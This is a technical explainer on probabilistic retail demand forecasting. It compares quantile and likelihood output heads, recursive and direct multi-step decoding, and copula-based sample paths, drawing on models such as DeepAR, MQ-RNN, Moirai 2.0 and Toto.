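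Skip connections and lagged inputs both lowered MQ-RNN's total loss, and lagged inputs lowered it more. MQ-CNN, which uses dilated convolutions, was the most accurate. However, MQ-CNN differs from MQ-RNN by more than a minimal change, and Wen and colleagues caution that their choice of hyperparameters may have influenced this result.

Eisenach and colleagues base their claim about DeepAR on the paper by Wen and colleagues, who did not run DeepAR. Wen and colleagues used Seq2SeqC as the recursive baseline instead. They described it as more general than DeepAR, because its encoder and decoder can differ, and more efficient, because it doesn't need repeated sampling.

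Seq2SeqC is a weak substitute for DeepAR because it uses a log-Gaussian instead of the negative binomial DeepAR would use for sales, and feeds back each week's predicted mean instead of a random draw. Feeding back the mean discards the uncertainty about the intervening weeks. If demand changes each week by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 10 units, the standard deviation 25 weeks ahead is 50. DeepAR's sample paths would spread out accordingly. A perfectly trained model that feeds back the mean would still predict a standard deviation of 10, because it treats the first 24 predictions as observed sales.

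Seq2SeqC differs from MQ_RNN in its output and training as well as its decoding, so its higher loss can't be attributed to recursive decoding alone. None of the variants isolates the effect of decoding, since even ML_RNN, the closest direct model to Seq2SeqC, also differs from it in training.

Wen and colleagues expected recursion to do worse at longer horizons, as errors accumulated, but they found that Seq2SeqC had "no disadvantage at long-horizon". MQ_RNN was still the most accurate model at every horizon, so this presumably means that Seq2SeqC did not fall further behind it as the horizon grew. Seq2SeqC's forecasts were usually flat, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the model relying too heavily on the means it fed back. A flat forecast may add little to the average error if most weeks are ordinary, but it would miss the seasonal peaks and promotions for which a retailer most needs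 to plan.

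## Quantile loss compared with likelihood when the rest of the model is fixed

MQ-RNN beat its log-Gaussian variant, which shows that quantile outputs can outperform one distribution family on one dataset. A general comparison of quantile loss with likelihood must account for how well the family fits and how much data there is. Statistical theory gives exact answers in the simplest case, where a forecaster estimates one quantile from n independent observations of the same quantity.

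### When the family is right

Suppose weekly demand for a product follows the same Gaussian distribution every week, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A parametric forecaster estimates both by maximum likelihood and computes the quantile as

Q̂ = μ̂ + z · σ̂,

where z is 1.28 for the P90 and 2.33 for the P99. In large samples, the variance of μ̂ is σ²/n, the variance of σ̂ is σ²/(2n), and the two errors are independent. The variance of the quantile estimate is therefore

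σ²/n + z² · σ²/(2n) = (1 + z²/2) · σ²/n.

A forecaster who instead minimises the quantile loss over the same n weeks gets the sample quantile. For the P90, this is the value with 90% of the observations below it. Its large-sample variance is the square of the standard error given earlier for directly estimated quantiles:

q(1 − q) / (n · f(Q_q)²).

The Gaussian density f is 0.1755/σ at the P90, so the variance of the quantile estimate is 0.09/0.1755² = 2.92 times σ²/n. At the P99 the density is only 0.02665/σ, and the variance is 0.0099/0.02665² = 13.9 times σ²/n.

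| Variance, in units of σ²/n | Fitted Gaussian | Sample quantile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.6 |
| P90 | 1.82 | 2.92 | 1.6 |
| P99 | 3.71 | 13.9 | 3.8 |

Both variances are proportional to 1/n, so their ratio is also how many times as much data the direct method needs to be equally precise. At the P99, it needs almost four times as many weeks.

### When the family is wrong

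Now suppose demand, measured in hundreds of units, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the parametric forecaster still fits a Gaussian. An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, so with plenty of data the fitted Gaussian has μ = 1 and σ = 1. Its P99 is 1 + 2.33 = 3.33. The true P99 is log 100 = 4.61, and more data won't remove the difference of 1.28.

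The direct estimate's error shrinks toward zero as the number of observations, n, grows. The exponential density at the P99 is 0.01, so the estimate's large-sample variance is 0.0099/(0.01²n) = 99/n. This falls below the Gaussian's squared bias, 1.28² = 1.64, once n exceeds about 60. The formula may be inaccurate for so few observations, since the sample P99 is then the largest one, but the exact variance of the largest of 60 exponential draws is 1.63, close to the formula's 99/60 = 1.65.

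The Gaussian estimate also has some variance of its own. Including it lowers the break-even point to about 50 observations at the P99, and the same calculation gives very different results at other quantiles:

| | True value | Gaussian's value | Gaussian's variance | Direct variance | Direct estimate better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.0/n | 1.0/n | at any large-sample n |
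| P90 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 6.8/n | 9/n | n is above about 4,900 |
| P99 | 4.61 | 3.33 | 16.5/n | 99/n | n is above about 50 |

The two distributions have almost the same P90, so assuming the wrong family adds little error there, and its lower variance gives it the advantage until the sample is large. This near match is specific to these two shapes. For the product that sells either nothing or 20 units, the fitted log-Gaussian's P90 was more than 50% too high. A family that is wrong overall can still be adequate at the quantile a buyer uses, but this can only be confirmed by checking that quantile.

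### From fixed samples to neural networks

These numerical thresholds don't apply directly to a neural forecaster, because n is then closer to the number of weeks that resemble the one being forecast than to the number of training examples. An ordinary week for a steady product resembles millions of others, so the variance is tiny and any bias from the assumed distribution family outweighs it. Far fewer weeks resemble a deep discount on a seasonal product just before a holiday, so the parametric head's lower variance could still matter there. The distinction isn't sharp, because the network shares weights across all these situations. Demand for different products in the same week is also correlated, so a million rows contain less information than a million independent observations would.

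A parametric head has to fit the distribution of demand given the network's inputs. Sales pooled over a year may have two peaks because they include both ordinary and promotion weeks. If the network receives the promotion calendar, the distribution for each kind of week may have a single peak, and a simple parametric family may fit it. Better inputs can therefore make a parametric head more adequate without any change to the head.

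The calculations also assume that each method finds the parameters that minimise its loss. Networks learn by small gradient steps and often stop well short of the minimum, so the gradients each loss produces during training can matter as much as where its minimum lies.

### How the two losses steer training

For a quantile forecast ŷ, the gradient of the quantile loss is −q when the outcome is above the forecast and 1 − q when it is below. The size of the miss makes no difference. For a Gaussian head, whose loss is the negative log-likelihood, the gradients are

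∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ² and ∂L/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴).

Both depend on the error and on the variance the network predicted. The table uses a forecast with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10, which puts the P90 at 113. It compares the upward push on each output after a slightly surprising week and after an extreme one. The last row instead uses a Student's t with scale 10 and three degrees of freedom.

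| Upward push on | Demand of 120 | Demand of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| P90, quantile loss | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean, Gaussian likelihood | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Variance, Gaussian likelihood | 0.015 | 4.5 |
| Centre, Student's t likelihood | 0.11 | 0.013 |

The second error is 15 times the first. Its gradient is 15 times as large for the Gaussian's mean and 300 times as large for its variance, so one extreme week can undo what the network learned from many ordinary weeks. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for training Moirai 2.0 with quantile loss. They warn that under likelihood the predicted variance can collapse or explode, and that outliers make the gradients unstable. But the last row shows that the instability comes more from the Gaussian than from likelihood itself. With a heavy-tailed family, the gradient for the centre shrinks as the error becomes extreme.

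Variance collapse is a separate danger, especially for mixtures. If one component is centered exactly on an observed value, narrowing it raises the density there without limit, so the likelihood has no maximum. The second loss that Cohen and colleagues added in Toto guards against this. It is a Cauchy loss, whose gradient also shrinks for very large errors, and it has a weight of 43% in the training loss. The quantile loss doesn't need this protection because it can't fall below zero.

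Likelihood training can also leave large errors uncorrected while the loss falls. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that dividing by σ² weakens the gradient wherever the network predicts a large variance. Suppose the forecast for an ordinary week is 5 units off with a predicted standard deviation of 5. The gradient on the mean has size 5/25 = 0.2. If a promotion week is 100 units off with a predicted standard deviation of 100, the gradient is 100/10,000 = 0.01, so an error twenty times as large produces a gradient one twentieth the size. A network that hasn't yet learned how promotions affect sales can lower its loss by treating promotion weeks as noise, and the small gradient then does little to improve its mean forecast for those weeks. Under quantile loss, the gradient on the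 median forecast has size 0.5 in both weeks.

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a sine wave with very little noise. A network trained with squared error fitted it in 100,000 updates, but one trained with Gaussian likelihood still fitted it poorly after 10 million. On a dataset of simulated sliding objects, likelihood training gave little weight to some of the examples because it assigned them high uncertainty, and these were the interactions that mattered most.

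The proposed remedy keeps the Gaussian and multiplies each example's loss by σ^{2β}, a factor treated as constant when computing gradients. With β = 0 this is the ordinary likelihood loss, and with β = 1 the mean gets the same gradient as under squared error. Setting β = 0.5 generally gave the best compromise. Someone who prefers a distribution head can therefore avoid much of this problem without switching to quantiles.

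The quantile loss has weaknesses too. Training is noisy for extreme quantiles. When a P99 forecast is correct, 99 of 100 comparable weeks push it down by 0.01 and one pushes it up by 0.99, and a training batch with 32 such weeks contains none above the P99 about 72% of the time. The loss also scales with demand, so it is a hundred times larger for a product whose sales are a hundred times larger, whereas the log-likelihood changes only by a constant when the forecast distribution scales with the data. Moirai 2.0 avoids this problem by normalising every series first. Quantile training can also fail outright, as it evidently did for MQ-CNN on road traffic, where the same network with a Gaussian output had a far lower loss.

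### Benchmarks that score with the training loss

Most recent comparisons of pretrained forecasters use the CRPS, approximated by averaging quantile losses. As *Zeus* (2026), a paper on a pretrained time series model, describes, benchmarks also divide by the sum of the absolute observed values, which gives the weighted quantile loss. Apart from this scaling, a quantile model minimises the same loss in training, while a likelihood model minimises a different one. Both losses have their lowest expected value at the true distribution, so the difference wouldn't matter for a model that could learn that distribution exactly. When neither model can, each learns the approximation that minimises its own loss, and the benchmark favours the quantile model's approximation. The same applies to MASE, a scaled absolute error for point forecasts, because a quantile model in effect trains its median on absolute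 error.

This is no flaw if the quantile loss matches the user's costs, as it can for a retailer. But a better score on such a benchmark doesn't show that the whole distribution is better, least of all at the P99, which the usual quantile levels leave out. A benchmark based on log-likelihood would favour models trained on likelihood, and it couldn't score a plain quantile model at all, because a handful of quantiles doesn't define a density. *DELPHYNE* compared single and mixture distributions on stock returns by log-likelihood, so that result has no bearing on quantile heads.

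### A single Gaussian does badly almost everywhere

Adler and colleagues ran the cleanest test of output heads. They took five pretrained forecasters (Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong), kept the networks fixed and stored the input vectors to the last layer. They then trained four new heads for each model on these vectors: quantile, Gaussian, Student's t, and a mixture of Gaussian, Student's t, log-normal and Laplace distributions. The new quantile head, which served as a control, performed as well as the original.

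Calibration error was the average gap, across quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, between the level and the share of outcomes below the forecast for that level. On six datasets, the Gaussian head was consistently underconfident, with intervals that contained more outcomes than they should, and in most cases it had the largest calibration error. Its point forecasts were about as accurate as those of the other heads, and only occasionally slightly worse.

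Heavy-tailed errors would produce this pattern. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1 in 90% of weeks and 5 in the rest. The best-fitting Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.84, because the few bad weeks inflate it. Its 80% interval is then too wide and contains 92% of outcomes. But its P99 is too low, and demand exceeds it about 2% of the time instead of 1%.

Adler and colleagues could not have observed the second half of this, because in their appendix on tails they measure calibration only at the 0.1 and 0.9 levels, and only for the forecasters' original quantile heads and the two baseline methods, not the replacement heads. They suggest levels such as 0.001 and 0.999 for future work.

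*Heads, Not Backbones* retrains the whole network for every head. It combines four networks with three types of head: a Gaussian, a mixture of four Gaussians, and a point head that outputs one value per step. It includes no quantile head. To score the point forecasts with the CRPS, the researchers placed a Gaussian around each one, with a fixed spread estimated from the training errors. The table shows the average percentage improvement in CRPS over a baseline network, TimesNet with a point head. The VIX is an index of expected stock market volatility.

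| | S&P 500 returns, monthly | S&P 500 returns, daily | VIX, daily | 10-year Treasury yield, daily | Euro–dollar returns, daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | −0.09 | +0.02 | −0.08 | −2.05 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian | +1.18 | +0.48 | −24.40 | −4.72 | −6.96 |
| Mixture | +3.59 | +0.97 | +3.84 | −0.62 | −0.06 |

The mixture was best on both sets of stock returns and on the VIX, and slightly worse than the baseline on the other two series. The Gaussian head was never the best, and it failed badly on the VIX.

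The researchers attribute that failure to spikes that a single Gaussian can't represent. This can't be the full explanation, because the point head's forecasts were also converted to single Gaussians for scoring and did about as well as the baseline. Unlike the point head, the Gaussian head learned its mean and variance together by likelihood. The gradient problems above are therefore at least as plausible a cause as the shape of the distribution, although the researchers didn't test them.

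The mixture's average advantage also doesn't hold at every quantile or in every period. For monthly returns one month ahead, its quantile loss was 8.9% lower than the point head's at the 5% quantile but 7.2% higher at the 1% quantile. Far enough out, a mixture of a few Gaussians still has the Gaussian tails of its widest component. The mixture's gain over a single Gaussian reached 13.9% for 12-month forecasts in the stagflation of the 1970s, but it was about 5% worse than the Gaussian one month ahead in both the dot-com bust and the 2008 financial crisis.

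The same weakness appears outside finance. In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) trained small networks on 57 tabular datasets, with at most 50,000 examples each. Reducing their mixture from three Gaussians to one clearly worsened both the CRPS and the likelihood, while using more than three made much less difference. Adler and colleagues also trained a conventional forecasting network, N-BEATS, with both losses and found that quantile loss beat Gaussian likelihood on all six of their datasets. But they chose the better loss by comparing quantile loss on the training data, which favoured the quantile version.

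### Flexible distributions against quantiles

The ranking is much less clear when the distribution family is flexible. In Adler and colleagues' experiment, the quantile, Student's t and mixture heads had very similar calibration on every dataset. Two other heads, which used mixtures of five Gaussians and of five Student's t distributions, did about as well, so Gaussian components are evidently adequate when there are several of them. The results don't cover slow-selling products, because the researchers summed the Walmart sales by department and store.

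In Dheur and Ben Taieb's study, a mixture trained with likelihood was even better calibrated than a quantile model. They trained identical networks in three ways: a three-Gaussian mixture with likelihood, the same mixture with the CRPS, and 64 quantiles with quantile loss. A statistical test still rejected the likelihood-trained mixture's calibration on 11 of the 57 datasets. Using more quantile levels consistently improved the quantile model's calibration, CRPS and sharpness, so a forecaster with only three levels might do worse than their 64-level model.

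They also found that a correction after training markedly improved calibration for every model. For quantiles, the correction shifts each forecast by an amount computed from held-out data. If the held-out P90 forecasts were too low too often, for instance, it raises future ones. Its guarantee assumes that held-out and future examples are interchangeable, which holds for shuffled tabular data but not for sales that change over time. A retailer could still use the correction, but with less assurance of calibration.

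The strongest evidence for quantile loss comes from the development of Moirai 2.0. Liu and colleagues started from the small version of Moirai 1.0, which outputs a mixture of distributions, and changed one thing at a time. They scored each version on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, relative to a simple seasonal forecast:

| Version | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0 small | 0.946 | 0.650 |
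| Decoder-only network | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| New training data | 0.850 | 0.580 |
| Quantile loss instead of likelihood | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| Recursive decoding of quantiles | 0.736 | 0.533 |
| Final model, after three further changes | 0.728 | 0.516 |

Replacing the mixture and its likelihood with nine quantiles and the quantile loss lowered MASE by 12.5% and CRPS by 4.7%. Liu and colleagues call this the largest single improvement, which is true for MASE, but for CRPS the new training data helped more than twice as much. In their abstract and conclusion, they instead credit most of the gains to the decoder-only network and the recursive decoding, but in their own results those two steps together account for only about 12% of the total reduction in MASE and 17% of the reduction in CRPS.

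Point accuracy improved more than the CRPS, which is odd. If the mixture had merely got the spread wrong, the CRPS should have improved more. Sampling noise is too small to explain the result. Moirai 1.0 typically draws 100 values per step, and for a roughly Gaussian forecast, taking the median of 100 draws raises the absolute error by less than 1%. More likely, the network trained with likelihood had learned worse central forecasts, perhaps because outliers or neglected hard examples had distorted its training. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and they don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

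They also did not try to stabilise the likelihood first. Cohen and colleagues report that Toto, which has a mixture head and the added Cauchy loss, took first place on GIFT-Eval in 2025, ahead of several quantile models. Toto's training data and network differed from those of the quantile models, so its win is weak evidence about the head, but it shows that likelihood training can produce a leading forecaster. *Toto 2.0* nevertheless switched to quantiles when the mixture became unstable in larger models.

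### Why Moirai 2.0 gained and the swapped heads did not

The findings differ partly because Adler and colleagues focused on calibration, while Liu and colleagues focused on scores that mix calibration with sharpness and accuracy. A model can do well on such scores and still be poorly calibrated. On blood glucose data, the classical method ARIMA had a slightly lower weighted quantile loss than TiRex, the best of the five pretrained models there, yet ARIMA's calibration error was more than four times as large (0.141 against 0.031). Changing the loss could therefore improve the CRPS without improving calibration.

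That can't explain the 12.5% drop in MASE, though, because Adler and colleagues also measured MASE and found it nearly equal across heads. The better explanation is that they trained only the last layer. All five of their networks had been pretrained with quantile loss, so each new head received features already shaped by that loss. Liu and colleagues trained the entire network under each loss. If likelihood mainly harms what the earlier layers learn, the harm would appear in their experiment but not when only the head is swapped. Attaching a quantile head to a network pretrained with likelihood would test this, as would retraining Moirai 2.0 with one of the stabilised likelihoods.

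Dheur and Ben Taieb also retrained everything, and their likelihood-trained mixture was better calibrated. Their data were small, normalised tables, whereas a pretraining collection holds millions of series with very different scales and many outliers, and likelihood gradients are least stable under those conditions. A retailer's data probably fall between the two, since the series all measure sales but include promotions, stock-outs and recording errors.

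For a buyer who uses the P50 and P90, these results make quantile loss the safer default, though they are stronger evidence against a single Gaussian than against likelihood in general. They are much less useful to a buyer who stocks critical parts to the P99, because neither Liu and colleagues nor Adler and colleagues scored any forecast above the P90. At the P99, the efficiency calculation favours a well-chosen family, but the misspecification calculation shows how large the error would be with a badly chosen one.

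## Recursive and direct forecasting, accumulated error and joint paths

The output head determines what a forecaster can represent about a single week. The choice between recursive and direct forecasting affects how errors grow with the horizon and whether the forecast captures any dependence between weeks.

### How a small error compounds

The simplest recursive forecaster is an autoregression with one coefficient. Let y_t be the amount by which a product's sales in week t exceed their long-run average, and suppose that

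y_t = φ · y_{t−1} + ε_t,

where ε_t is unpredictable noise. The best forecast for next week is φ · y_t. A recursive forecaster feeds this back in as if it were an observation, so its forecast for k weeks ahead is φ^k · y_t, and any error in its estimate of φ goes through the same power.

Suppose φ is 0.95, the forecaster estimates 0.97, and sales this week are 100 units above average:

| Weeks ahead | Best forecast of the excess | Recursive forecast | Error |
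|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 97 | 2 |
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 14 |
| 26 | 26 | 45 | 19 |
| 52 | 7 | 21 | 14 |

With three years of weekly data from one product, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.025, so an error of 0.02 is ordinary. That error makes the forecast 2% too high at one week and 72% too high at 26 weeks. Measured in units, the forecast error peaks after about 25 weeks and then shrinks, because the forecasts from the true and estimated coefficients both return to the average. If the true coefficient is 1, shifts in demand are permanent, and an estimate of 1.02 turns an excess of 100 units into a forecast excess of 280 after a year.

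The direct alternative fits a separate coefficient for each horizon, by regressing y_{t+k} on y_t. An error in the one-week coefficient then has no effect on the 26-week one. But each long-horizon coefficient is harder to estimate. With n weeks of data, the large-sample variances of the k-week coefficient are

recursive: k² · φ^{2k−2} · (1 − φ²) / n,

direct: [(1 + φ²)(1 − φ^{2k}) / (1 − φ²) − 2k · φ^{2k}] / n.

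The two variances are equal at k = 1. For φ = 0.95, the direct variance is 1.4 times the recursive one at ten weeks, 2.9 times at 26 weeks and 13 times at 52 weeks. So if the one-step model has the right form, recursion is more precise even after its error has compounded. This is because the recursive method builds in the decay of the influence of this week's sales as φ^k, whereas the direct method has to estimate the near-zero 52-week coefficient from noisy data.

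### When the one-step model is wrong

Direct forecasting has the advantage when the one-step model leaves something out. Suppose 80% of the variance in sales comes from a slow component that behaves like the series above, and the other 20% is noise that affects only a single week. The correlation between sales k weeks apart is then 0.8 × 0.95^k. For next week, the best coefficient on current sales is 0.76. A recursive forecaster raises this to the tenth power and gets 0.06 for ten weeks ahead, but the best ten-week coefficient is 0.48. If sales are 100 units above average this week, the recursive forecaster predicts they will be 6 units above average in ten weeks, when it should predict 48. Its squared error at ten weeks is 22% higher than the direct forecaster's. More data won't help, because 0.76 is already the best coefficient for one week ahead.

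Chevillon and Hendry (2004), in *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, list a closely related omission and regime shifts among the cases where direct estimation can be more accurate. They conclude that in finite samples, direct estimation improves accuracy only if the model is misspecified and the series is also non-stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour changes over time. With plenty of data, misspecification alone is enough, as the example shows. Chevillon's (2007) survey, *Direct Multi-Step Estimation and Forecasting*, also lists forms of non-stationarity among the conditions that favour the direct method.

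The evidence from economic data is mixed. Chevillon (2008) describes several comparisons in which direct forecasting brought no real improvement and others in which it helped significantly. He notes that many of the negative results come from post-war US data, which had no massive shifts. Retail demand probably shifts more often, which would favour direct forecasting. *A unifying view on multi-step forecasting using an autoregression* (2010) shows that for autoregressions the two methods are the extreme cases of a single technique, partial least squares, so intermediate choices are also possible.

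Neural networks reduce the weaknesses of both recursive and direct forecasting. An LSTM can average over many past weeks to separate the slow component from the noise, which removes the misspecification in the example. A direct network such as MQ-RNN shares its weights across horizons, which reduces the error that comes from estimating 52 separate coefficients.

### Training on real sales and forecasting from samples

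DeepAR may also lose accuracy because it trains on actual sales but forecasts from its own draws. If its one-step distributions were exactly right, this mismatch would make no difference, because a sample path would be statistically indistinguishable from a real sales history. With an imperfect model, a few draws that are too high can put the network in a state it rarely encountered in training, where its next distribution may be even less accurate.

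Feeding a model's average forecasts back as inputs causes a mismatch with real histories even when the model is perfect, because a sequence of averages is smoother. This may partly explain why Wen and colleagues' recursive baseline produced flat forecasts.

Salinas and colleagues knew that the mismatch had caused problems in language tasks, but they observed no harm in forecasting. They also tried scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the observed values in training with the model's own samples. It did not notably improve accuracy, and it slowed convergence. The recursive baseline of Wen and colleagues had also shown no particular weakness at long horizons. Two years later, however, Wen and Torkkola (2019), in *Deep Generative Quantile-Copula Models for Probabilistic Forecasting*, still described error accumulation as a weakness of autoregressive models. Settling whether it harms DeepAR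 would require training a direct version with the same output head, encoder and training windows, and comparing the two at each horizon.

### What weekly quantiles leave out

Recursion also produces sample paths, which contain information that a table of weekly quantiles lacks. Suppose a supplier delivers every two weeks, so the retailer has to cover both weeks' total demand. The forecast for each week is Gaussian with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. The total has a mean of 200 and a variance of 800 · (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two weeks given everything known at the forecast creation time.

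| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | P90 of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.3 | 236 |
| 0.5 | 34.6 | 244 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 251 |

The weekly forecasts are identical in all three rows, so the retailer can't tell from them which P90 to use. Adding the two weekly P90s, 125.6 units each, gives 251, which is the correct P90 for the total only if the weeks are perfectly correlated. The gap between the P90s for independent and perfectly correlated weeks widens with the number of weeks. For eight weeks, the P90 of the total is 72 units above the mean in the first case and 205 above it in the second.

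With DeepAR, the retailer adds the two weeks' draws within each path and takes the P90 of the 200 totals. If a high draw in the first week raises the network's forecast for the second, the totals vary more than they would if the weeks were independent.

Salinas and colleagues tested whether this dependence was real by shuffling each week's draws among the paths in DeepAR's forecasts of Amazon sales. Shuffling destroys the link between weeks but leaves each week's distribution unchanged. Forecasts for the total over nine weeks became less well calibrated, and their P90 loss was 10% higher. DeepAR had evidently learned useful dependence between weeks. The test doesn't show whether recursion is the best way to learn it, because it didn't compare DeepAR with another method for producing paths.

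A score computed week by week can't measure any of this. The shuffled and original paths have the same CRPS in every week, so a benchmark that averages CRPS over horizons would rank them equally.

### Which questions need paths

Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, sort forecasting tasks into six types and ask what kind of forecast each one requires. Applied to a retailer, their answers are roughly these:

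| Question | Retail example | Are weekly quantiles enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for one step | Demand in week 12 | Yes |
| Band for a whole path | A range that contains demand in all of the next 12 weeks | Only with extra calibration or a cautious correction |
| Probability of an event over several steps | Demand this quarter exceeds the warehouse's capacity | No |
| First crossing and persistence | How long weekly demand stays above what staff can pack | No |
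| Total over a window | Demand between two deliveries | For the mean, approximately; for its quantiles, no |
| Scenarios | Plausible seasons on which to test a plan | No |

The Bonferroni correction makes each weekly interval wide enough for the band to keep its coverage even in the worst case, where misses in different weeks never occur on the same path. For a 90% band over 12 weeks, each weekly interval then needs 99.2% coverage, which requires the quantiles at about 0.4% and 99.6%. Most quantile forecasters output nothing more extreme than the P10 and P90. The corrected band is also wider than necessary if the weeks are correlated.

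Answering the other questions also requires the copula, which describes dependence between weeks in terms of quantile levels, such as how often a week above its own P90 follows another such week. Any copula can be combined with any set of weekly distributions. Perez-Diaz and colleagues use this to prove that weekly distributions alone don't determine the probability of events that depend on several weeks. In the two-week example, the chance that demand exceeds 120 units in both weeks is 2.5% if demand in the two weeks is independent and 16% if it is perfectly correlated.

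Computing weekly quantiles from sample paths requires no assumptions but discards the dependence between weeks, so reconstructing paths from the quantiles requires an assumption about that dependence. Direct forecasters with parametric outputs, such as the log-Gaussian ML_RNN, have the same limitation. DeepAR avoids it because it samples recursively, not because it uses a negative binomial distribution.

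Few recent models provide joint paths. Of the pretrained forecasters that Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed, two-thirds produce only point forecasts or a parametric distribution for each step. Amazon's first Chronos model generated sample paths, but its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, output quantiles. Their developers reported that the newer models were more accurate and faster, but users who need totals across time steps now have to model the dependence between steps themselves.

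Wang, Cevik and Bodur (2020), in *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts*, used DeepAR's sample paths as demand scenarios in a production planning problem. They compared the resulting plans with ones based on a one-coefficient autoregression. DeepAR's scenarios improved their measure of cost relative to perfect foresight by 20% on average. That improvement combines the effects of better weekly forecasts and better modelling of the dependence between weeks, and they didn't compare DeepAR with a quantile forecaster.

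### Forecasting the totals directly

A direct forecaster can avoid the dependence problem by predicting the totals directly. *Distribution-free multi-horizon forecasting and vending system*, by Quenneville-Bélair, Wolff and colleagues, describes an Amazon system that does this. Each forecast has a lead time, the number of weeks until the window starts, and a span, the number of weeks it covers. Predicting all 1,378 possible windows in a 52-week period would be wasteful, so the network outputs nine quantiles for selected combinations of lead time and span, called mesh points, and the system interpolates the rest.

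This method trains on exactly the quantity a buyer needs and makes no assumption about dependence between weeks. However, the separate forecasts can contradict each other. Demand can't be negative, so the P90 for a two-week total can't be lower than the P90 for either week, but the quantile loss doesn't enforce this. The Amazon system therefore adjusts the forecasts to make them consistent. A mesh of totals also doesn't provide forecasts of first crossings or runs of high demand.

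Madeka and colleagues (2018) observe that the simplest way to avoid contradictions is to discard the multi-week forecasts and assume the weeks are independent. They cite earlier work in which both inventory costs and the right stock level rose with the correlation of demand, so assuming independence greatly underestimates both. They instead generated sample paths, which are consistent because every total comes from the same simulated weeks.

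### Adding dependence to quantile forecasts

A copula can turn weekly quantile forecasts into paths in three steps:

1. Extend each week's quantiles to a full quantile function Q_k, which gives the demand at any level between 0 and 1.
2. Draw one level u_k for each week from the copula, so that a high level in one week tends to accompany high levels in nearby weeks.
3. Use Q_k(u_k) as the demand in week k.

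Suppose the copula draws quantile levels of 0.84 and 0.76 for two weeks, the second of which has a promotion. If the 84th percentile for the first week is 120 units and the 76th percentile for the second is 260, the sampled path is 120 units, then 260. Sampling this way doesn't change the direct forecaster's weekly distributions or feed predictions back into the network, so errors don't accumulate.

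Wen and Torkkola used one neural network for both the quantile functions and a copula that depends on the inputs. Adding the copula reduced the P90 loss for demand over multi-week intervals by 28%, from 1.396 to 1.010. A quantile forecaster can therefore gain much of the information that recursion provides, although this comparison doesn't include DeepAR.

Simpler methods estimate the dependence separately. *Efficiently generating correlated sample paths from multistep time series foundation models* takes the weekly distributions from a pretrained forecaster and joins them with a copula, which needs few parameters because the autocorrelation of time series is fairly predictable. The documentation for Nixtla's NeuralForecast library offers a Gaussian copula and the Schaake shuffle. The shuffle draws values for each week independently, then rearranges them so that their ranks match those in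 past stretches of the series. If weeks 1 and 2 had their highest values in the same past stretch, their highest draws go into the same path.

A forecaster can also reuse whole sequences of past errors. *Scenario generation of intraday electricity price paths for optimal trading* (2026) adds historical error paths to a new point forecast, which preserves any dependence among those errors. This assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which is doubtful for a promotion much larger than any before it.

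Some shortcuts assume dependence between periods without estimating it. *Scenario Predict-then-Optimize for Data-Driven Online Inventory Routing* (2024) generates extra demand scenarios for planning deliveries by picking two neighbouring quantile levels at random and drawing demand from between them in every period. A scenario that starts between the P80 and the P90 therefore stays there throughout. In the two-week example, this would give a P90 near the perfectly correlated figure of 251, even if the weeks were independent.

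Kan and colleagues avoid the two-part construction with a multivariate quantile function, which turns a vector of random numbers into a complete path in one pass, with dependence between the weeks. An ordinary quantile function always rises with the quantile level. Their model extends this condition to vectors by computing the path as the gradient of a convex function.

### Feeding back quantiles in Moirai 2.0

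When a forecast extends beyond the steps that a pretrained forecaster predicts in one pass, the simplest method is to feed its median predictions back in as inputs. Like feeding back the mean, this discards the uncertainty about the steps already predicted.

Liu and colleagues designed Moirai 2.0 to retain more of the forecast's uncertainty from one step to the next. The model first predicts nine quantiles, from the P10 to the P90, and makes nine copies of the history, each extended by one of them. It then predicts nine quantiles from each copy, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 candidate values for each new step, and reduces these to nine by taking their P10 to P90. This recursive decoding lowered the CRPS on GIFT-Eval from 0.553 to 0.533.

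The procedure still loses part of the uncertainty. Suppose demand is 100 units now and changes each week by an independent Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 10, and that a perfect model predicts one week per pass. The different methods give these P90s:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True P90 | 112.8 | 118.1 | 122.2 |
| Feeding back the median | 112.8 | 112.8 | 112.8 |
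| 81 candidates reduced to nine | 112.8 | 113.7 | 115.5 |

The nine quantiles leave out the top and bottom tenths of the distribution, so their standard deviation is 7.7 instead of 10. Each later round of feedback starts from a forecast that is already too narrow.

Forecasting in longer blocks reduces the number of recursive rounds. When Liu and colleagues let an intermediate version of Moirai 2.0 predict several patches per pass, its CRPS fell from 0.560 to 0.527. This is one of the few comparisons that change little besides the amount of recursion, although predicting further ahead also changes what the network learns in training. Moirai 2.0 is still weaker at long horizons, ranking fourth in point accuracy among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval for short forecasts, sixth for medium ones and eighth for long ones.

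### One pass or several in Toto 2.0

The first Toto model forecast one patch at a time and fed back random samples. *Toto 2.0* replaces this with contiguous patch masking. In training, the model predicts runs of up to 16 consecutive patches whose values are hidden. To make a forecast, it appends hidden patches for the whole forecast period and predicts them all in one pass. With 32 steps per patch, the retailer's 52 weeks fit into two patches, and the forecast requires no feedback.

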